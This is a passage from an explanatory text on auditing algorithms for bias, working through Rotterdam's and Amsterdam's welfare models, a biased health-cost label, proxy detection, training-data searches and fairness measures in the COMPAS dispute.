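P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

C stands for a person's other characteristics, which take the same values, c, on both sides. To test whether sex affected the scores, the team made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores therefore came from the recorded sex. The team then compared how many people in each copy passed the high-risk threshold, and ran a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within the pairs is larger than chance would explain. Researchers test language models similarly, by changing one detail in a text.

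Changing everyone into a parent of one child put only 1.09 times the expected share above the threshold, compared with the original 1.7. Most of the original gap therefore came from traits that tend to accompany parenthood.

Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's in the real records, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only sex differed. Other traits, perhaps women's better Dutch, had offset part of the effect of sex in the real records. In the high-risk group, women were overrepresented by a factor of 1.13 and men underrepresented by a factor of 0.90, so women were about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged (1.13 ÷ 0.90).

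Age had a much larger effect. Varying age alone, at ten-year intervals, produced average scores between 0.45 and 0.559, and scores fell with age.

Language also had a large influence. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy of the records and good Dutch in another, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged in the poor-Dutch copy. The journalists changed several language inputs together, as would happen for a real person. The most influential of these inputs recorded whether someone had met the Dutch language requirement for welfare recipients. In the real records, people who hadn't met it were almost twice as likely to be flagged as people who had. In the altered copies, they were still more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had met it 720 days earlier.

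According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high-risk based on language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. However, poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for origin. The model flagged both Turkish speakers and Dutch speakers less often than average, so it did not rate every migrant group as riskier.

The second test can also miss bias that works through proxies, just as changing the sex on the technician's form did. If the model penalises mothers through the length of their past relationships, changing only the parenthood inputs doesn't measure that penalty. So the small figure of 1.09 doesn't rule out that the model disadvantages parents, and the 1.7 from the real records is closer to what parents as a group experienced.

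### Records that describe impossible people

Altering a record can produce a combination of inputs that no real person could have. If an investigator marks a childless man as a parent but leaves his number of children at zero, the model receives a combination that was absent from its training data, and its output is a poor guide to how it treats real fathers. The journalists found more than 130 dependencies of this kind in the city's code and data. They changed linked inputs together, such as the parent marker and the number of children. The city stored district as nine separate yes-or-no inputs, so they changed all nine at once.

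These rules caught contradictions but not every implausible person. A copy in which everyone is over 60 may still include someone with a child at primary school. Such rare combinations can distort an average, and an investigator is likely to create more of them as she changes more inputs.

As a check, the team repeated all its tests on synthetic records generated with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that imitates how each variable is distributed and how the variables are related. The software rated the synthetic data 85.58% similar to the original, and the team removed 137 rows that broke one of the rules. Most results were similar, and the penalty for poor Dutch was even larger. But in the simple comparison of men and women, synthetic men were slightly more likely to be flagged, the reverse of the result from the real records. When only sex was changed, women still scored higher in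 both datasets, so that finding is more reliable than the simple comparison.

### Combining characteristics

Because the trees combine inputs, the journalists also tested whole profiles. They based these on interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated and on the traits that had raised scores in the earlier tests. One profile, "Sara", is a single mother with money problems. Another, "Yusef", is a migrant from Iraq who speaks Arabic, has not passed his Dutch exam and shares a flat.

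The WIRED story shows how each trait affected the risk ranking by starting with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changing his profile step by step until it matches Sara's. Rank 30,000 is the riskiest, and anyone above 27,000 is in the top tenth.

| Change to the record | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 16,815 |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
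| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

A similar series of changes turns the same man into Yusef, who ranks 28,746. His biggest jump, 5,245 places, comes from living with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood.

The ranks are estimates. The city gave the journalists only the average and spread of its real scores, so they simulated 30,000 scores along a bell curve with those values. Scores on such a curve cluster in the middle, where a small increase moves a person past many others, so the number of places a record moves is a poor guide to how heavily the model weighed a trait. Converted back into scores, the ranks imply that trouble with bills raised this record's score slightly more than the change of sex did, though it moved the record less than half as many places.

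Across the whole dataset, struggling mothers were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite traits. The gap was widest when the journalists combined both profiles. When they changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% passed the high-risk threshold, over five times the share when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man. People in the training data had higher scores than the city's welfare population as a whole, so the real threshold would have been lower. At an approximation of that threshold, nearly half the migrant mothers would have counted as high-risk.

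The journalists chose these profiles partly because they expected them to score high, and compared them with profiles they expected to score low. The fivefold gap therefore shows how far apart two people's scores could be, and most pairs of real claimants would have had much closer scores.

### What the missing outcomes left open

The leaked records did not include the labels showing who had broken the rules, and the city refused to supply them, so the journalists could not compare error rates as ProPublica had done with COMPAS. They showed that the model gave women higher scores than men with otherwise identical records, but could not determine whether women who had followed the rules were more likely to be flagged than men who had, or whether a score of 0.6 meant the same risk for women and men.

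The audit can't refute a defender of the model who says that some groups break the rules more often and that a model built to find violations should reflect this. Even with the labels, the journalists could not have settled the question without knowing which people the city had chosen at random, because a group that attracts more tips will have more recorded violations. Dutch authorities also have broad leeway to profile people when they look for welfare fraud, and courts were still considering the limits of that leeway when the story appeared.

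The missing labels have also limited later work. The journalists published their code, results and synthetic data, which Versluis used to train similar models in *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (2025). Giving some records more weight reduced the gaps between profiles, but without labels Versluis could not check whether the fairer models were worse at finding violations.

The results apply to the version that the city used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, so earlier versions differed, but they probably behaved similarly because about 70% of the inputs matched those of the 2017–2018 version.

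### How the city replied

The journalists sent Rotterdam their methods and results and gave it three weeks to respond, whereas reporters often allow days or hours. The city called the findings "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable". It accepted that the model was biased, said its own tests had also suggested this, and asked the journalists to delete the leaked data. It also agreed that the Dutch language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

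Rotterdam's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city says it changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model later that year.

The city then began work on a successor. The privacy assessment from January 2023 proposed training the new model only on people the city had picked at random, so that bias from tips and themed checks would not carry over, and using techniques that would let staff explain a person's score. At the time, the city was choosing people for re-examination by random sample. By September 2023 it had paused work on the new model as well.

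## Examining the training data

An investigator who obtains the hospital's file of managers' ratings can look for bias in it before running the model. She first checks what the model learned to predict, because a model with the wrong target can be unfair even if every record is accurate and every group is well represented.

### What the label measures

The label is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, such as a technician's rating after one year. The investigator compares it with what the deployer wants to know and looks for reasons the two might differ more for one group than for another. She can often do much of this from the design documents, without seeing any records.

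The best-documented case of a wrong label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that helps hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The researchers got the model's scores, its inputs and the patients' later health and costs by working with a large hospital that used it. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

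The model did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked the predictions only against the label, actual costs, would have found very little wrong.

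The researchers then compared the scores with illness. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile, and at that score Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they face more barriers to getting care. A model that accurately predicts Black patients' costs will therefore underestimate how ill they are. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes such a model as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

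To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the white patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu present the 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had that year, which a model can only predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, and the results are a better guide to what a new label can achieve:

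| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the new model was worse at finding the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict cost, so choosing a label partly means deciding what the programme is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should identify who chose the target and which alternatives they considered.

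The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Changing only the label reduced the measured bias by 84%.

### How the records came to be selected

The investigator next asks how each record got into the file. She needs the dates, sources and any rules the developer used to exclude records, so she can compare the people in the file with the people the model will score.

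The hospital's file has ratings only for people it hired, and this can distort the model in either direction. If managers used to hire women only when they were outstanding, the women in the file would be better technicians than most women who apply, and the model might overrate female applicants. If the hospital lost its best women to a competitor before their first review, the model might underrate female applicants. Applications from rejected candidates would show how they differed from the people hired, but not how well they would have done the job.

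### Who is missing

To check representation, the investigator divides each group's share of the training data by its share of the people the model will score. By this measure, Rotterdam's training data had far too few people under 27.

An investigator should check raw counts as well as percentages, especially for combinations of traits. Suppose women who have taken a career break make up 1.5% of both the applicants and the training data, but the training data covers only 400 people. The group then contains six women, and a single bad rating lowers its share of good ratings by about 17 percentage points.

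Auditors can't count groups that the training data doesn't record. Many companies don't collect data on race, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that these estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones, because their errors vary with geography and income. The paper recommends treating tests that use estimated race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

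### Whether the labels are equally reliable

Even a sensible label may be less accurate for one group than for another. The hospital in the American study recorded costs well for everyone, but managers' ratings depend on who gives them. Obermeyer and colleagues give a similar example from policing, where models predict recorded crime, which depends partly on how closely the police watch each group.

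To test the ratings, the investigator needs a measure of performance that the managers did not produce. The laboratory might log how often each technician has to repeat a test. If women get lower ratings than men who repeat tests equally often, the ratings probably understate how good the women are. The log could be unfair too, for instance if supervisors give women the more difficult samples.

If there is no second measure to compare the ratings with, an investigator can ask two people to rate the same employees independently, then check whether they agree as often about women as about men. This detects careless or inconsistent rating, but it won't detect a prejudice that both raters share.

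### Which inputs act as proxies

Unfair ratings of women do the most harm when the inputs reveal who is a woman, because the model can then learn to score women lower. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this by removing inputs one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with the protected characteristic. The biased labels affected the model's fairness less as the remaining proxies became weaker.

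A proxy can be a single input, such as a postcode or a surname. It can also be a combination of inputs that reveal little separately, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a "complex" proxy. An applicant's degree subject, first job and preferred hours might together identify her sex fairly reliably, so checking each input alone is not enough.

The usual check is to train a second model, called a classifier, to predict the protected characteristic. The investigator gives the classifier the inputs the hospital's model uses, without sex or the ratings. She trains it to predict sex on some of the records, then tests it on the rest.

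Plain accuracy can mislead her. If 90% of the people in the file are men, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. The balanced error rate avoids this problem by giving both groups equal weight:

balanced error = (share of women classified as men + share of men classified as women) ÷ 2

The classifier that always answers "man" has a balanced error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A classifier that never makes a mistake scores 0%.

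Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connected this number to selection rates. They noted that when men and women are selected at different rates, the selections roughly predict sex. In the earlier example, the hospital invited 250 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women. Someone who guessed that everyone invited was a man and everyone rejected was a woman would be wrong about 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a balanced error of 40%. If no classifier could predict sex from the model's inputs with a balanced error below 48%, then no model using only those inputs could have produced those selection rates.

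The same reasoning gives a threshold for the four-fifths rule, the American rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact worth investigating:

threshold = 1/2 − β/8

Here β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. If a model invites 30% of women, the threshold is 46.25%. If the lowest possible balanced error is above that and the model uses only these inputs, its impact ratio can't be below 0.8.

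#### What the classifier's error does and does not prove

A low error proves that the inputs contain information about sex, but not that the hospital's model uses it, since the model might give those inputs no weight. An input can also be both a proxy and a legitimate measure of ability. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst on this point and gives the example of a bank whose model predicts default from postcodes, which also correlate with racial origin. Removing such an input may make the model less accurate, so finding a proxy doesn't settle whether the developer should drop it.

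A high error is reassuring only if the investigator used a good classifier. Feldman and colleagues found that better classifiers are more sensitive detectors, so a weak one may miss a complex proxy that the hospital's model has learned.

The check also becomes much less useful when few people are selected. Suppose a model invites 2% of men and 1% of women. The impact ratio is 0.5, but guessing sex from the model's decisions gives a balanced error of 49.5%, barely better than a coin toss. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that a high balanced error does not rule out disparate impact. For a job with hundreds of applicants per place, the investigator would learn more by comparing selection rates directly.

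### Searching the text behind language models

These checks are hard to apply to the training data of a large language model. Most of the text comes from the web, has no column for sex or race, and was not collected to predict any particular outcome. Most developers also keep the data secret. Investigators have made the most progress with the few models whose developers publish it.

One of these is OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The training data for its 32-billion-parameter version contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A search engine called infini-gram can count any exact phrase in a collection of that size because it has already sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there. An investigator could use it to compare how often "she is a nurse" and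 "he is a nurse" appear. The counts would miss other wordings of the same idea and include sentences that criticise the stereotype.

#### Tracing an output to its sources

Investigators can also start from something the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to find passages in a model's response that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

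If OLMo assessed the laboratory technician and wrote that she "may struggle to readjust after a long absence", the tool could find training documents containing that phrase. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the response. Influence functions, an older method, try to estimate how much each training example affected an output, but they need too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

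The tool also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool performed poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens because each new name broke the match. It would probably also miss a reworded stereotype. A bare grade such as "6 out of 10" contains almost nothing to trace.

### Auditing collections of images and captions

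Developers have trained image models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Earlier audits mostly examined the captions or small samples of the images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in all the images they could still download.

Software found the people in each image, and the team discarded those too small to judge, leaving about 200 million people. Classifiers then labelled each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. The team had trained them on examples where three AI models mostly agreed. The gender labels were fairly reliable. Human judges often disagreed with each other about race or ethnicity, and the classifiers' labels matched human judgements about as often as two humans agreed.

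About 42% of the people in the images appeared to be men and 35% women. White people were the largest labelled group, about four times the size of the next largest, although more than half the people had no clear label for race or ethnicity. The team also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. In images whose captions contained any of these words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. A caption about a crime may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't show how often the images portray people as criminals.

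The team then tested whether the models had the same gender associations as the data. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the matching images showed women. They compared this with the associations in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and with the gender of the people the image generator Stable Diffusion drew when given the word. The gender balance in the data predicted roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias from word to word. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the data caused that share of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people matched the words.

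### What the EU's public summaries reveal

For most commercial language models, the main public source of information on training data is a summary required by Article 53 of the EU AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models must publish it using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect.

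Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, and none came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of those six companies. The lab judged that another 46 models should have had a summary.

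A summary can satisfy much of the form and still be of little use to someone investigating bias. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text and describes it as multilingual with strong English coverage. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but doesn't specify which version. It describes the types of website OpenAI crawled without naming any sites. It gives no figures for how often different groups of people appear or how the material portrays them.

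An investigator who knows which version of Common Crawl a developer used can search the same archive herself. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most of the summaries that mention Common Crawl omit the version, and that no provider listed the specific websites it had crawled. Smaller developers have sometimes disclosed more. The Polish project SpeakLeash, for example, reported that its data included Wikipedia pages in two minority languages, Silesian and Kashubian.

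### Why the data cannot settle whether the model is biased

*Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that the same training data can produce both discriminatory and non-discriminatory systems. Suppose 90% of the people in the hospital's file are men. A developer who includes years out of work as an input may get the formula that gave the technician 62 and the man 74. Leaving that input out would give them equal scores, even with the same file. Developers can also give some records more weight than others, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, so a count of the records may not reflect how much each group influenced the result.

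The image models show the same mismatch on a larger scale. For some words, CLIP leaned towards men when the data leaned towards women, or the reverse. An investigator who predicted the model's bias from how often the matching images showed women would have got the direction wrong for those words.

Balanced data can be just as misleading. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for finding biased labels on a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race. The method could still identify which outcome produced the least bias, because the problem with using cost as the outcome does not depend on the number of patients of each race. If the hospital added more women to its file but kept the managers' harsh ratings, the model would have more examples of the same unfair penalty to learn from.

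## Comparing outcomes between groups

To find out how a model treats different groups, an investigator has to compare its decisions about them. She either runs the model on many real people's data or gets a record of the scores it has already given. The simplest comparison needs only each person's group and the model's decision. Most others also need the true outcome, such as whether someone the model flagged had really broken a rule. Rotterdam refused to give journalists those outcomes for its welfare model, but Amsterdam gave them totals for its own.

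Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to choose which new welfare applications the city's investigators should examine, a choice caseworkers made by hand. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model's 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

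### Five measures from four counts

Each decision has one of four results. If the model flags an application that deserves investigation, that is a true positive (TP), and if it flags one that doesn't, that is a false positive (FP). An application it wrongly lets through is a false negative (FN), and one it rightly lets through is a true negative (TN). Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the city's original model, which work out to roughly these numbers per 1,000 applicants:

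| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (TP) | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly let through (FN) | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly let through (TN) | 226 | 393 |

All the common group measures divide some of these counts by others:

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | FP ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
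| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (FP + TP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | about 41% | about 56% |

The false positive rate suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. The model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position. The false discovery rate suggests the opposite, because a flag was more likely to be a mistake when the applicant was Dutch. A critic and a defender of the model could each quote a correct figure. Both rates use the same 177 and 137 mistakes, but the false positive rate divides them by everyone in the group with nothing wrong, and the false discovery rate divides them by everyone in the group the model flagged.

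These figures depend on reviewers' judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The data were also unusual because the counts imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The share of a group that truly has the outcome is called its base rate.

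### Choosing a measure

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate mostly measured the model's efficiency. However, the false positive share is a percentage of everyone in a group, including people who deserved investigation, so it can hide a difference in how the model treats people who did not. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

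*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the choice of which error rate to equalize to the consequences of the decision. Equal false negative rates may matter most when a flag only leads to a second look, but equal false positive rates matter more when it leads to detention, because a false positive then means locking up someone who would not have offended. Smart Check falls between these cases because its second look could include a home visit.

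### Reweighting, and a pilot that reversed the bias

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

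The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training record counted. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among applications that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those that did not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap in false positive share almost disappeared.

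Reweighting substantially widened another gap, the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also widened the gap for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that fixing the figures for migrants overall could leave migrant women, for example, no better off.

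In mid-2023 the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problems. In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot and went back to using caseworkers, although it had found that their decisions were biased too.

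Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the change in who was flagged. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public register of government algorithms, still gives the pre-pilot finding that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

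### How the city ran the journalists' tests

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals because the city could not legally share applicants' records. The totals were the four counts for eight characteristics, including sex, Dutch citizenship, parenthood and whether applicants were under 30, 40 or 50. The city supplied them for the training data, the first test and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting.

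The journalists could not rule out wrong or invented figures, though they saw no sign of tampering, and their results largely matched the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not reproduce its own work exactly. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test records, and some of its new figures for the reweighted model differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain.

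An investigator in this position can at least check that the totals agree. The counts for men and women should add up to the same number of applications as the counts for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, unless some records lack one of the labels. This check catches careless mistakes, but not figures that were falsified consistently.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about group measures began in 2016 with ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The reporters compared its scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended over the next two years, and counted any rating above low risk as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly predicted that 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants would (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black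 defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate).

In its *Response to ProPublica*, COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's reporters had found something similar in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), with the tool correctly predicting reoffending 59% of the time for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

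Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right. Writing p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and FDR for the false discovery rate, her equation is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any model because it only rearranges the four counts. For the non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, the right-hand side is 597/403 × 177/354 × 354/597, which simplifies to 177/403, the false positive rate of 44%.

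In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool's false discovery rate and false negative rate were both 40% for each group. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A developer could close that gap only by making one of the other two measures unequal, unless the tool made no mistakes.

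Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. They asked for three things:

- A score means the same in each group. Of the people given a 60% risk, 60% really do reoffend.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

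All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool can predict perfectly.

For example, suppose a tool gives everyone either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and both scores are accurate in each group. Group A has 70 people at 60% and 30 at 20%, while group B has 30 at 60% and 70 at 20%. In group A, 28 of the people with the higher score and 24 of those with the lower score will not reoffend, so the average score of the people who do not reoffend is about 42%. In group B the corresponding numbers are 12 and 56, and the average is about 27%. People who do not reoffend therefore have a higher average score in group A, even though each score means the same in both groups. The proof applies equally to scores given by people, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the problem.

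None of this proves that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that unequal error rates do harm when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. The base rates may also be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It distorted measures that depend on the base rate, including the false discovery rate, but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova used the same data, so her figures of 51% and 39% are probably too high.

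### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

These proofs show only that the gaps can't all be zero, so they don't rule out shrinking all of them. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, in the share flagged, or in both. Bias in the false discovery rate did increase when Amsterdam reweighted its data.

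The original model provides a counterexample. Suppose the city had ignored it for about a third of non-Dutch applicants, chosen by lottery, and flagged a third of those at random:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 50.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 35.1% |
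| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 46.0% |

Every figure in the last column is now closer to the Dutch figure. This is a bad way to narrow the gaps, because it makes the model worse for non-Dutch applicants. The share of correct decisions about them falls from 58% to 54%.

Better predictions can narrow all the gaps too. If the city had found information that cut the Dutch false negative rate to 48% while raising the false positive rate only to 28%, all four gaps would have shrunk and the model would have been more accurate. So a developer who says a gap is mathematically unavoidable still has to show that no better model was available.

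The conflict becomes harder to avoid as the permitted gaps between groups approach zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come arbitrarily close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps of up to five percentage points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of flags that are correct. They found that many combinations of these measures were possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

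They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets, with mixed results. They could satisfy all three limits for groups defined by race when predicting employment in New York, whatever share of people they selected. They found no solution for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points. They selected people using their known outcomes, which made the task easier than it is in practice. The experiment therefore shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a developer could train a model to find it.

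A developer can also set a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which a common threshold of 0.50 produces false positive rates of 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and nearly equalizes the false negative rates. But by Chouldechova's equation, the share of group B's flags that are correct drops from 68.5% to about 54%. A hospital that did this for women and men would also be treating applicants differently because of their sex, which is itself a legal problem.

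Passing more measures can't certify a model as fair either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. The proof treats every difference between the groups as potential unfairness, including differences no one would object to, so it doesn't show that a model with good results on several sensible measures is unjust. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off that matters most. If an audit reports the four counts for each group, readers can work out any of the measures above.

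### The impact ratio and the z-test

Hiring records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed in the job, so auditors rely heavily on selection rates. Suppose the hospital's model selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The gap might still be luck. The two-proportion z-test compares it with the variation that chance alone would produce:

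z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined, which is 105 of 200, or 52.5%. The numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is about 0.071, so z is about 2.1. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant, because a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time if the model treated both groups alike.

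With 40 men and 40 women and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.75 but z falls to about 1.3. The result is no longer significant, but this doesn't show that the model is fair, because the sample may be too small to reveal a real difference. In a very large sample, even a small difference can be significant. If a model selected 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z would be about 4.5, but the ratio would be 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. Using both tests guards against both mistakes.

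In Amsterdam's pilot, whether a 22% higher rate of wrong flags for women could be due to chance depends on the rate for men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applications came from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, z would be only 1.4, and the reversal might be chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, z would be 2.8, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

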